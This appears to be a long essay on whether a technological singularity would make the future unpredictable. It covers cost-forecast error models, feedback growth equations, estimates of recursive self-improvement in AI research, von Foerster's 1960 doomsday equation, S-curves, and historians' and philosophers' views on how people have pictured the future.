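Solar panels have a K of about 0.15. With 20 years of data, the variance ten years ahead is 0.0225 × 15, or 0.34. Its square root is 0.58, and e^0.58 is about 1.8. So the true cost has roughly a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the forecast. Fifty years ahead the factor is about 7.3, so the forecast still gives a range, but a very wide one.

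Farmer and Lafond tested the model by using data from past years to forecast the later costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly cost changes. The errors grew with distance much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. After they correct for this, the factors for solar panels become about 2.2 at ten years and 15 at fifty. The fifty-year figure extrapolates far beyond the 20 years they tested.

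The test slightly overstates the method's accuracy. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including crude oil and nuclear electricity. They could identify these because they had the whole record, but a forecaster in 1970 would not have known which costs would stop falling.

Some forecasters predict costs from the total number of units produced so far instead of from the date, which might seem safer if AI is going to speed up production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that in the vast majority of cases they erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. This may be because production has usually grown at a fairly steady rate. A sudden jump in production would make their forecasts differ.

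### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider the possibility that AI will produce a century of technological progress in a decade. In the solar example, this means replacing τ with 10τ, so the forecast error reaches any given size in a tenth of the time.

| Years ahead at the ordinary pace | Years ahead at ten times the pace | One-standard-deviation factor |
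|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 5 | 7.3 |
| 100 | 10 | 39 |

Uncertainty of a factor of 39 would make a cost forecast nearly useless for most purposes, and people would face it after ten years instead of a hundred. The uncertainty would still come from the same causes, so the difference is one of degree, though a very large one.

The table assumes that the forecaster knows the acceleration is coming. If costs normally fall by about 10% a year, they fall by a factor of 2.7 in a decade and about 22,000 in a century. A forecaster who expected a decade of normal progress but got a century's worth would be wrong by a factor of about 8,000, far more than the table's 39. Most of the risk of error in such a forecast comes from not knowing whether or when the acceleration will happen.

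Farmer and Lafond's data also hint that faster progress may reduce forecast accuracy by more than the table shows. Compressing ten ordinary years into one would raise the yearly noise K by a factor of √10, about 3.2, because variances add. But across the technologies they compared, K rose roughly as the improvement rate to the power 0.72, so a technology that improves ten times as fast is about five times as noisy. They knew of no reason to expect this in advance, and suggested that investors may trade risk against returns or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

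This is worse than E(ct), but it doesn't imply a new kind of unpredictability. The comparison is between different products, such as milk and hard drives, and may not hold for a single technology that speeds up. The pattern also comes from ordinary industrial history, so superintelligence can't be the reason computer memory is harder to forecast than milk.

### Growth that feeds on itself

So far the pace of change has been fixed from outside. In an intelligence explosion, progress would set its own pace. The simplest equation for this is

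dA/dt = gA^(1+ε),

where A is the level of technology, g is the initial growth rate, and ε is the strength of the feedback. If ε is zero, A grows exponentially. If it is negative, progress gets harder as it goes along, and the growth rate falls. If it is positive, the growth rate rises with A. Starting from A = 1, the solution is

A(t) = (1 − εgt)^(−1/ε),

or e^(gt) when ε is zero. For any positive ε, the bracket reaches zero at t = 1/(εg), and A becomes infinite. This is a finite-time singularity, in which a growth equation reaches infinity at a definite date. With g at 2% a year, the results are as follows.

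| ε | A after 10 years | After 50 years | After 90 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.21 | 2.25 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0 | 1.22 | 2.7 | 6.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 4 | 100 | infinite |

After ten years the three worlds differ by about 2%, a gap that one ordinary year's shock in the solar example would hide. A forecaster with a decade of good data could therefore still be unable to tell which world she was in. After a hundred years, one world has quadrupled its technology and another has advanced far beyond that.

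This limit on prediction comes mostly from ordinary uncertainty about the value of ε. People can estimate ε, and a better estimate improves the forecast more than a better measurement of a chaotic system does. If they know that ε is 0.5 to within 10%, they know the date of the singularity to within about ten years, and halving the uncertainty in ε roughly halves the uncertainty in the date. Prediction is hardest when ε is close to zero, because a small error can then change its sign, which determines whether there is a singularity at all.

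The equation does make one common kind of forecast, the average, unusable. Suppose a forecaster's beliefs about ε follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.25. She gives about a 2% chance to ε being 0.5 or more, which is enough to make her average forecast for A after a hundred years infinite, while her median is still 7.4. She can avoid the problem by giving medians and ranges.

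Feedback also shortens the prediction horizon without changing the kind of uncertainty. Suppose forecasts beat the baseline only until A has grown a hundredfold. With ε at 0.5, a forecaster at the start can predict 90 years ahead, but the horizon falls to 9 years once A reaches 100 and to about 11 months once it reaches 10,000. In each case, the forecast covers the same hundredfold growth. This model could explain why Vinge's science-fiction writers found it harder to see ahead, without assuming minds that people can't understand.

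The argument is weaker if ε itself changes. Past growth reflects feedback among human researchers, so it may be a poor guide once machines do the research. A similar change may have happened before, since Hanson has argued that growth jumped to a new rate with farming and again with industry. But if the new value of ε depends on what superhuman minds can do, forecasters can't estimate it from records of human research, a problem they did not face with printing or steam.

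### How strong the feedback is in AI research

Economists have begun trying to measure this number for AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) takes A to be algorithmic efficiency, which rises when training a system to a given standard takes less computing. Better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. In the equation above, 1 + ε corresponds to the percentage by which discovery speeds up when A rises by 1%. If that figure is below 1%, progress peters out unless people keep adding researchers and computers, but if it is above 1%, progress accelerates even when they add none.

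They break the condition into three factors, whose product must be greater than 1:

- The first is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They put it at about 1, since both have roughly tripled each year.
- The second is how much an extra point of AI capability adds to research effort. They have almost no direct evidence for this.
- The third is how many points of capability come from better algorithms. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale, and estimate a gain of 6.5 points each time efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7.

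The second factor must therefore be at least 1/6.5, so each extra point would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. To estimate the actual increase, Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with its Claude Opus 4.8, which are 16 points apart. Anthropic's engineers had reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. The sixteenth root of four is 1.09, which implies a productivity gain of 9% per point and makes the product of the three factors about 0.6.

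These figures imply that AI progress is not accelerating by itself and that ε is negative. The economists also think the fourfold gain is very likely too high, and a smaller gain would lower the product further. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from helping researchers a little to helping them a good deal, so the latest points may have a larger effect than the early ones.

The first factor is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that run from 1.5 times a year at small scale to 10 times a year when researchers count every part of the process. If the figure of 10 is right and research effort still triples, the first factor is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to roughly 7% a point, below the estimate of 9%. So the sign of ε, which separates the world that fizzles from the world that runs away, depends on which published estimate one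 uses. Two of the economists wrote in METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) that the calibration was very loose and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. METR is a research organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, is more favourable to an explosion, arguing that if AI systems could do all of AI research, feedback could overcome the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. This need not conflict with the later estimate, because Cunningham and colleagues measured the help AI gives human researchers now, while Eth and Davidson asked what would happen after AI replaced them. If a doubling of efficiency let a company run twice as many automated researchers on the same computers, the second and third factors would together come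 to about 1, and whether an explosion happened would depend on the first factor, for which the estimates lie on both sides of 1.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, which Davidson later wrote with Tom Houlden, gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Their model limits how far software can improve, so nothing in it needs to become infinite. In the terms used here, they guess that c is probably more than three but probably not more than ten.

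An acceleration could also be real and brief. Suppose that training a system involves two processes, each using half of the total compute, and that AI can improve only the second. Even if AI reduced the second's compute to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt and think it very likely that AI will help with some parts of training more than others. Shortages of data, or of computers for running experiments, could have the same effect. A forecaster who measured ε during a spurt would wrongly predict an explosion, because the measurement would not reflect the limits that later end the spurt.

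Cunningham and colleagues say they don't know how human researchers and AI systems combine, because this depends on "the returns to intelligence", which nobody understands well. If superintelligence does bring a new kind of uncertainty, it would enter the model here. Companies could measure and publish every other quantity in the model now.

### Two dates that have come due

Two writers of the past century extrapolated accelerating curves to specific dates, which have now arrived or nearly arrived. The earlier was the American historian Henry Adams, who started from the doubling of coal production, extended his "Law of Acceleration" to human thought, and concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest (Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025).

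Adams calculated the date in a 1909 essay, using the odd assumption that the length of each phase of history is the square root of the number of years the previous one lasted. If the mechanical phase ran for 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, the next would last about 17 years and the one after that about 4, so thought would reach its limit in 1921. If the mechanical phase lasted until 2000 instead, the limit would come in about 2025.

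Thought did not reach its limit in either year. Adams's method deserves no credit for picking 2025, when AI was advancing very quickly, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If he had counted the 400 years as 4,800 months, the next phase would have lasted 69 months, and the limit would have come in 2006.

In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that most animals compete for food when crowded, but people can communicate and join forces against nature, so a larger human population might grow faster. Their equation, which has an ε of about 1.01 in the notation used above, fitted the estimates with a typical error of 7%. It predicted that the population would become infinite in 2026.87, give or take five and a half years, and they gave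 the date as Friday, 13 November 2026.

The equation took a long time to fail, but for early October 2026 it gives a population of well over a trillion, when the actual figure is about 8.3 billion.

| Middle of the year | Population from the equation (billions) | United Nations estimate (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1985 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
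| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |

For about thirty years, the world's population was larger than the equation predicted. As late as 1987, Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". By 2010, the data no longer supported the model, according to an abstract for a meeting of the Canadian Mathematical Society.

People could have spotted the equation's failure sooner by watching the growth rate instead of the total. In 1980 the equation implied growth of 2.1% a year, but actual growth had fallen to about 1.8%. The total was still above the equation's prediction only because it had started above it. Anyone making a similar forecast about AI today might do well to check whether growth is still speeding up, as well as whether the latest system lies on the curve.

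Hardly any country's population has ever grown by much more than 4% a year from births alone, and the equation required faster growth than that for the whole world from about 2002. A careful reader in 1960 could have used this biological limit to work out that the equation would break down even earlier, at least a generation before doomsday. The cause was harder to foresee, and turned out to be mainly that people chose to have fewer children.

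Von Foerster and colleagues claimed that Charlemagne could have used their equation to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The margins narrow because, if the equation is right, more data fix its date more precisely. This gives no reason to think that the equation is right. The date was also less certain than it seemed, because *End of the world in 2026?* shows that a doomsday near 2100 fits the population data reasonably well if one changes the exponent.

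They wrote in their subtitle that population will approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown", and they wanted governments to prevent this by reducing family size to a little over two children. Time magazine reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. The paper was sound as a conditional prediction of the kind Popper allowed, and its condition stopped being true. But they also made a forecast that has not come true. They wrote, "with considerable confidence", that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, so that people would be squeezed to death rather than starve.

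### Curves that level off

Most things that grow quickly eventually slow down. The standard equation for this is

dA/dt = gA(1 − A/L),

which gives an S-shaped curve that flattens as A approaches a ceiling, L. Growth is fastest in absolute terms when A is half of L. Early on the curve is almost the same as an exponential one, and that makes the ceiling very hard to estimate. Take growth of 10% a year from A = 1. After 20 years a technology with a ceiling of 100 has reached 6.9, and one with a ceiling of 1,000 has reached 7.3. After 60 years they have reached 80 and 288.

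The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis has used S-curves to argue that there will be no singularity. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) uses a list of 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, that he drew up about twenty years earlier. He treats a milestone as adding more complexity if the next one follows sooner. Kurzweil used the same milestones to argue that a singularity is near. An exponential curve and an S-curve fit the complexity values about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the last point.

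The exponential curve places the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the S-curve places the next two in 2033 and 2078. Modis argues that none of the exponential curve's five milestones has happened, and that complexity has therefore peaked and will now decline.

Modis is probably right to reject the exponential. One could make a case for gene editing or language models, but it would be very hard to find five events between 2009 and 2021 that rank with agriculture or the printing press. This doesn't show that the S-curve is correct, because its first date can't be checked until 2033. Modis also decides what counts as a milestone. He suggests that a cluster of advances in AI, robotics and other fields could be the milestone for 2033, but someone who dated the same cluster to 2023 would conclude that the exponential's milestones were just arriving late.

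An S-curve can also fail because the forecaster sets the ceiling too low. For example, a curve fitted to internet use when people needed a desktop computer to go online could easily have left out the people who later got online with cheap smartphones. A ceiling holds only while the product and its uses stay the same, so Popper's objection that a trend is not a law applies here too.

Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that a new one takes over each time, so that progress as a whole is what Fisher and Severini describe as a "cascade of S-curves". This has been roughly true of computing, where transistors replaced vacuum tubes and chips replaced separate transistors. But it only describes what has already happened, and the equation for one S-curve doesn't show whether another will follow.

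### What infinity in an equation means

No population or economy can be infinite, so a growth equation that reaches infinity on a certain date must stop being accurate before then. That limit on how long a pattern can continue is sometimes a useful prediction. In 1960, it was correct and fairly important that human population could not keep following its past growth pattern for another 66 years. The equation doesn't predict whether growth will then level off, collapse or continue under some new rule.

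A finite-time singularity is also different from a prediction horizon. Von Foerster's equation gives a definite population for every day before the singularity, so anyone who trusted it could predict the approach to infinity exactly. It gives no population for the day after only because it omits whatever stops the growth. That is a gap in one model, whereas Vinge was talking about a limit on what people could know with any model.

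Growth can also keep accelerating without reaching infinity in finite time. If dA/dt = gA ln A, the growth rate rises as A does, but A is finite on every date because its logarithm grows exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in finite time, which is narrower than Good's meaning. It is also too narrow for forecasting, because the world can become unrecognisable long before any capability is infinite.

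An explosive equation therefore shouldn't be dismissed just because infinity is impossible. In the case where ε is 0.5 and A becomes infinite after 100 years, a physical limit might stop growth when A reaches one million. A would still grow a millionfold, and it would follow the unlimited equation exactly until about five weeks before the end of the 100 years.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) applied this approach to a model of world economic output since 10,000 BC. The model combines feedback with random shocks, so it gives a range of dates when output becomes infinite instead of a single date. The shocks matter more than they do in Farmer and Lafond's model, because a favourable shock in one century also makes the next century grow faster. The median date was 2047. Roodman did not believe that output would become infinite then. He took the result as a sign that human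 history is unstable, and that steady growth of a few per cent a year might be a less natural assumption than it seems.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus tested for signs that computers were about to make growth explode. If they were, productivity growth should be speeding up, for example, and a rising share of income should be going to the owners of capital. Most of his tests came out negative, and he concluded that a singularity was not near. His data are from before AI systems did much research or wrote much code, so they can't show whether the feedback has strengthened since. But economists can repeat his tests whenever new figures come out, without knowing ε or picking a date.

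## Historical and textual studies of how people have pictured the future

If the far future is always hard to predict, people in the past should have found theirs as hard to predict as we find ours. Many of them wrote down what they expected, so historians can check whether they thought the future was uncertain and what they were uncertain about.

### Whether the future has always seemed open

People have worried about what will happen to them for as long as they have left records. At Dodona in north-western Greece, visitors to the oracle of Zeus scratched questions on strips of lead, asking whether to marry or make a voyage, or whether they would have children. By the fourteenth century, Italian merchants were insuring their ships. In 1425 the government of Florence opened a dowry fund. A father could deposit money for a young daughter, and if she married, her husband could collect a much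 larger sum once seven and a half or fifteen years had passed after the deposit.

All these people were mainly uncertain about which of several familiar things would happen, such as whether a ship would arrive or sink, or whether a girl would marry or die young. The Florentine fathers could assume that dowries would still exist.

The German historian Reinhart Koselleck argued in *Futures Past* (1979) that people began to see the future differently in the eighteenth century. He used "space of experience" for what people remember or have learned from others, and "horizon of expectation" for what they hope, fear or plan. For a peasant or craftsman in earlier Europe, the two nearly coincided, because change was so slow that his grandparents' lives were a good guide to his own. Educated people read history as a store of useful examples, since they expected similar situations to recur. Expectations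 that went beyond experience were about the afterlife or the end of the world, and Christians took them from prophecy. In about 1704, for instance, Isaac Newton calculated from the Bible that the world would not end before 2060.

Koselleck argues that expectation broke away from experience in the modern period. Part of his evidence is that words changed meaning. "Revolution" had suggested a return to an earlier state, like a planet returning along its orbit, but writers came to use it for a break that led to something new. According to the page for his book *Futures Past* on the website of Suhrkamp, its German publisher, ever faster change left people less time to gather experience and adapt.

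Stories about ideal societies changed in a way that fits his thesis. Thomas More set his Utopia (1516) on an island that a traveller had already visited. In 1771 the French writer Louis-Sébastien Mercier set his ideal society in Paris in the year 2440. Mercier's Parisians have much better laws and morals than the Parisians of 1771, but hardly any new machines.

Some historians think the contrast is too sharp. Medievalists have complained that it makes the Middle Ages look more static than they were, and through the Florentine fund, a government and thousands of families did plan up to fifteen years ahead. In the thirteenth century, the English friar Roger Bacon described ships without rowers, carriages without animals and flying machines. These sound like expectations that went beyond experience, but even he claimed that people had already built such things in antiquity. The historian J.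 G. A. Pocock objected that Koselleck's method suited German culture but not that of other countries. The method also relies mainly on what educated people published, which is better evidence of how they talked about the future than of how well they predicted it.

These objections suggest that the change was slower and less complete than Koselleck thought, but not that it never happened. People have probably always been uncertain about which familiar events would occur, but uncertainty about what kinds of things could occur seems to have become common only in the last three centuries or so. People associate this second kind of uncertainty with the singularity, so a sceptic can fairly say that it is much older than computers, but not that it has always existed. If the future has already become uncertain in a new way once, it could do so again.

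### An outline or a blur

In *The Discovery of the Future*, a lecture given at the Royal Institution in 1902, the novelist H. G. Wells (1913) hoped that people could come to know the future in outline. A friend had told him that one can know no more about it than about which way a kitten will jump next. Wells replied that people had once been just as ignorant of most of the past. Shakespeare could know only the parts of it that people had remembered, told each other or written down. Geologists and other scientists later used inference to describe reptiles no human had ever seen, as confidently as they would describe a rhinoceros. Wells thought that a similar use of inference could give people "a working knowledge of things in the future" along certain lines.

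He did not expect to foresee individual lives, and he thought they mattered little to the general outline of the future. The Spectator (1902) reported his view that the world would have been very much the same if Napoleon had never been born.

The comparison with geology is weaker than it looks, because geologists have bones and rocks to work from and forecasters have no physical evidence from the future. Wells believed that the events of AD 4000 are as fixed as those of 1600, but admitted that we have practically no material for knowing them. Forecasters have to assume that some regularity will continue, and Popper's warning about trends applies to most regularities in human affairs. The remark about Napoleon also depends on the effects of individuals roughly cancelling out. That may be true of eight billion people, none of whom is much cleverer than the rest, but it would be false of a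 single superintelligence that controlled everything.

Wells was unusually confident about prediction, but he made an exception for whatever would come after human beings. He considered this the most fascinating and most insoluble question in the world. He was thinking of evolution over a very long time, so he may have found the question hard because of its distance. Still, several decades before anyone had built an electronic computer, he doubted that prediction would work for our successors.

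Steven Shaviro (2021), in *Extreme Fabulations*, a study of science fiction, takes almost the opposite view, calling the future "unavoidably vague and multifarious" and arguing that we can neither know it in advance nor steer it. Like Keynes, he contrasts the world with a casino, because the world has no fixed set of possible outcomes and so nobody can work out their relative probabilities. He thinks science fiction invents characters who live through changes that nobody could have foreseen, rather than trying to predict the future. This may be how novelists kept writing after Vinge's colleagues found that they couldn't see past a singularity.

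An endless list of outcomes is less of an obstacle than Shaviro suggests, because outcomes can be grouped. The Italian merchants could not have listed every way to lose a ship, but they could still price the risk by counting all losses together, whatever the cause. This worked only because they had seen many voyages. In a world without precedents, a forecaster can still group the outcomes but has no record of how often each group occurs.

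Shaviro's argument applies to every future, so it gives no reason to think a singularity is special. It also doesn't bear on whether the outlines of a prediction last longer than its details. In the preface to *Singularities* (2013), a book about singularity fiction, Joshua Raulerson was startled by how many details in his manuscript had lost their urgency in a year or two, though he thought the larger historical trajectory still held. Wells would have expected this, but one writer's judgment of his own book is weak evidence.

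### Whether the singularity has already happened

If something like a singularity has happened before, people can study how it affected their ability to predict the future. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), the statistician Cosma Shalizi claims that the singularity was the industrial revolution, which was over by the end of 1918, and that it had all the supposed features of a singularity. Technology grew exponentially, but so unpredictably that even geniuses could not extrapolate far ahead. Human life changed in profound and disorienting ways, the old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion with machines. Vast, inhuman systems for processing information also spread across the world, which Shalizi identifies as the market and modern bureaucracies, and which treat people "like straw dogs".

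The economic historian Brad DeLong reprinted the argument and observed that our ancestors would barely recognise a working day now, even in the oldest professions. The science-fiction writer Terry Bisson thought the singularity had already happened, within his mother's lifetime. He once drove her along the new bypass around her small town, past the neon signs of Walmart and McDonald's, with Elvis on the radio and a telephone ringing in the car, and she sat up and asked, "What happened here?"

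Whether people recognise a world is a poor test of whether anyone could have predicted it. The bypass might have surprised Bisson's mother just as much if planners had published a drawing of it thirty years earlier. Only one item on Shalizi's list, the one about failed extrapolation, is directly about prediction, and he gives no examples of it.

Damien Sullivan had made a similar case in September 1998, in one of the messages by Finney and colleagues. He had heard that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel, yet companies make both. A chief executive has an ordinary human mind but bases decisions on far more preparatory work than one mind could do. Sullivan concluded that superhuman achievements had arrived long ago, through language, money, writing and law. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference had already said that this version of the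 singularity happened centuries earlier.

If markets and companies count as superhuman, they are a useful test of whether people can predict something that outperforms them. Economists can predict that a price cap well below the market price will cause shortages. But hardly anyone can reliably predict next month's share prices, because current prices already reflect most of what traders know. Similarly, people can often predict that a strong chess player will win without being able to predict the moves.

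The test is less reassuring than it seems because companies consist of people. Their goals are mostly familiar, such as profit, and their employees can explain to outsiders what they are doing. Shalizi himself says his inhuman systems "are not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence". People can partly predict these systems even though no one fully understands them, but that is different from predicting a mind whose ideas no person could have had.

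Sullivan also conceded that one kind of singularity had not happened yet. If people merged into a pool of shared thinking abilities, science-fiction writers might be unable to imagine the result, even if an economist noticed only a modest rise in national income.

### Growth eras

Robin Hanson divides human history into eras, each with its own steady growth rate, and calls the changes between them singularities. He has tried to quantify these earlier singularities, using population to measure growth in the hunting era.

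| Era | Approximate time to double | Speed-up over the previous era |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 900 years | 250 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 60 times |

If growth sped up again by the same factor, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months. The figures for prehistory are rough guesses, and two changes of era are very few to generalise from. But a forecaster in 1700 who knew about the first change and expected the next to be equally large would have predicted that the economy would come to double every 3.6 years. That is about four times too fast, but a forecast that farming-era growth would continue would have been about sixty times too slow.

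Hanson's eras suggest one way the same kind of uncertainty could arrive sooner. A Greek in 500 BC could have predicted correctly that most people would still be farmers 900 years later. On Hanson's figures, the economy doubled about once in that time, and it now doubles in 15 years. If foresight depends only on how much the economy grows in the meantime, we should be able to predict how people will earn their living in 15 years about as well as that Greek could for AD 400. That seems roughly right, though nobody has enough old forecasts to check it properly.

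### The view from 1700

A few people in the decades around 1700 did make long-range forecasts. In 1696 the English statistician Gregory King estimated that England and Wales had 5.5 million people, and predicted that this would double to 11 million by about 2300. The population reached 11 million between the censuses of 1811 and 1821, roughly 480 years early. King assumed that growth would stay about as slow as he believed it had always been, which is how Koselleck says people thought before the modern period.

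Other forecasts did better. In 1705 Edmond Halley predicted that a comet last seen in 1682 would return in about 1758, and it did. In 1661 the clergyman Joseph Glanvill suggested that people in later ages might talk with someone as far away as the Indies as commonly as his contemporaries wrote letters. He had only a vague hope that "sympathetic" effects like magnetism would make this work, but he correctly picked out something that people would want and that might be physically possible.

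We can compare their position with ours if we allow for how much changed between 1700 and 2000. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that world output grew about a hundredfold in those three centuries. The comparable question for us is how well we can foresee a world with superintelligence after another hundredfold growth, whether that takes a century or, at Hanson's growth rates, five to twenty months.

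In some ways we are better placed than Halley and King were. We know far more physics than Halley did, so we can rule out more. We also know that growth has changed speed before, and people have been arguing about superintelligence for decades without having seen one. King was wrong by centuries, apparently because he did not consider that anything like the industrial revolution might be coming.

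In another way, we may be worse placed to predict the future than people were in the past. Someone in 1700 could safely assume that humans would be running the world in 2000. They could have predicted from their own feelings and their neighbours' behaviour that people would fall in love, quarrel over inheritances and flatter the powerful. This method kept working after the arrival of both farming and industry. It would be much less useful for predicting a superintelligence, unless its makers had given it motives like ours.

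Consulting one's own feelings has always been an imperfect way to predict how people will live. A man who tried it in 1700 would probably have been wrong about votes for women, family size and church attendance in England. But he understood the kind of creature he was making predictions about, and losing that advantage would be a new cause of uncertainty. On questions about machines or population, he was probably worse off than we are.

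### Religious patterns

Some writers think people describe the singularity as special because it resembles a religious hope. A character in Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*, quoted in the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, calls it "the Rapture for nerds". In the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised, the novelist David Brin placed Vinge's idea in a long tradition of hopes that people could rise to a higher state. He said most people in this tradition had relied on prayer, good conduct or mental discipline, while more recent members had relied on knowledge. His examples of recent members were Marxists, Freudians and enthusiasts for eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies.

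The philosopher Max More, who founded a group that promoted using technology to overcome human limits, saw "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes" in the idea of the singularity. Anders Sandberg complained that saying nobody can predict anything after the singularity ends all inquiry, just as "It is the Will of God" does among believers. Christians have long had something like this claim. St Paul told the Corinthians that no eye had seen and no ear had heard what God had prepared for those who loved him.

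These resemblances are real, but explaining where a belief came from doesn't show that it is false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest and physicist, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. Wells had told his audience in 1902 that science had abolished the idea of a beginning a finite time ago. In the 1960s radio astronomers detected the faint radiation that a hot, dense early universe would have left behind. Lemaître's religion had no bearing on whether he was right. Similarly, La Vie des idées (2020) connects Koselleck's interest in the crisis of the modern world with his service on the eastern front and his years as a Soviet prisoner, but this is no reason to doubt what he says about peasants.

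A religious origin can still weaken the evidence from people's feeling that they face a wall. If many people would feel this whether or not a wall was there, the feeling is weak evidence that there is one. This weakens the testimony of Vinge's fellow novelists more than it weakens his arguments. It also affects Brin, who thought a singularity was highly likely and gave as a reason that the alternative was "simply too awful to accept".

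More objected to the idea of a singularity mainly on practical grounds unrelated to religion. He argued that a superintelligence would have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money and work with slower people and organisations, so he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Whether or not he was right, the idea could still appeal to people for religious reasons.

### A horizon that depends on the observer

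Alexander Chislenko, another contributor in 1998, thought people kept discovering a unique turning point because they naturally notice whatever is about to peak, and all of earlier history then looks like preparation for it. They had been excited in turn about population growth, energy use, expansion into space, and computer memory and speed. He remembered calculating with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

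This fits von Foerster's doomsday equation well, since it appeared shortly before population growth began to slow. It fits computing less well, because Chislenko expected people to lose interest in computing soon too, but 28 years later they are paying more attention to it than ever.

Chislenko also pointed out that every prediction has an observer, who chooses what to measure. Like Lorrey, he preferred to speak of a horizon, which he called a "Concept Horizon". He thought the future of society was already unpredictable for most people, because they had no useful model of how society worked, but that research groups with better models might see further than anyone had before. A claim that the future is unpredictable should therefore specify for whom. People who think a singularity is different in kind can answer that it would be unpredictable for every unenhanced human, however good their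 models.

### Open futures and "The Future"

Dale Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, objects to the phrase "The Future". He uses "futurity" for an openness in the present that exists because many people, with different things at stake, are struggling over the world they share. "The Future" is a destination that someone describes from their own position, and it mostly reflects their hopes and fears. He draws partly on the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who compared every human action to a birth because it begins something whose consequences nobody can know. He also thinks accounts of superintelligence draw much of their appeal from traditional descriptions of God.

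In this picture, the future is unpredictable because there are many of us and we are free to act, which has been true for as long as there has been politics. A singularity could therefore make the future either more open or less. Millions of new kinds of minds joining the struggle would increase what Carrico calls futurity. If one superintelligence made every important decision, there would be much less of it, as there would be under lock-in. He would presumably regard that as a disaster, but it would not make forecasting harder.

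Carrico's dismissal of AI has held up poorly. He thought better chips would no more produce a superintelligent machine than a growing pile of abacuses would, but companies have since made AI systems far more capable, largely by using much more computing power. However, his distinction does not depend on the abacus comparison.

### A dispute about history

Fisher and Severini examined the arguments for and against the view that artificial general intelligence will transform society. They call people who hold this view transformationalists and their opponents sceptics. Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Weak sceptics are willing to predict technology over the long run but disagree about how fast it will grow, while strong sceptics think such predictions are worthless or not worth making.

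According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the dispute has to answer three questions, at least implicitly. Can a machine be intelligent, and could we tell if it was? How far ahead is it reasonable to predict technology? Will innovations come faster than the bottlenecks that slow them? They argue that science cannot prove an answer to any of these, and conclude that the two camps disagree mainly about how history and technological change work, and less about technical facts. This would explain why people who know the same facts about AI can disagree so completely. They mention that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own worries to being "mildly depressed".

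Fisher and Severini's conclusion is about whether AI will transform society, and it doesn't automatically apply to whether people could foresee the result. Hanson, for example, expects a huge transformation and thinks economists can say a good deal about it. Fisher and Severini may also be too pessimistic about evidence. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strongly AI progress feeds on itself, which is close to measuring whether innovations outpace bottlenecks. Fisher and Severini themselves cite an estimate that the productivity of research halves about every 13 years. Such figures are uncertain, but they could change a reasonable person's mind.

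### Whether a closed horizon is new

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler held that people, especially the young, can no longer picture a future for themselves, and that this is unprecedented. Vanvlasselaer (2025), in *Un avenir commun au sein de la société numérique*, explains his idea of disruption, in which innovation moves faster than society can adapt and breaks up the groups in which people cooperate. Laws restricting a technology, for example, are often out of date by the time legislators pass them. Stiegler believed that earlier societies eventually recovered from such shocks by building new institutions and shared expectations, but that the next shock now arrives before societies have recovered from the last one.

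This claim shows how a steady increase in the pace of technological change could have a sudden effect. If people need about twenty years to adjust to a major technology, it matters little whether such technologies come every hundred years or every fifty, but it matters a great deal whether they come every twenty-five or every ten. The cause would still be ordinary acceleration, but someone living through it might feel that they could no longer picture the future.

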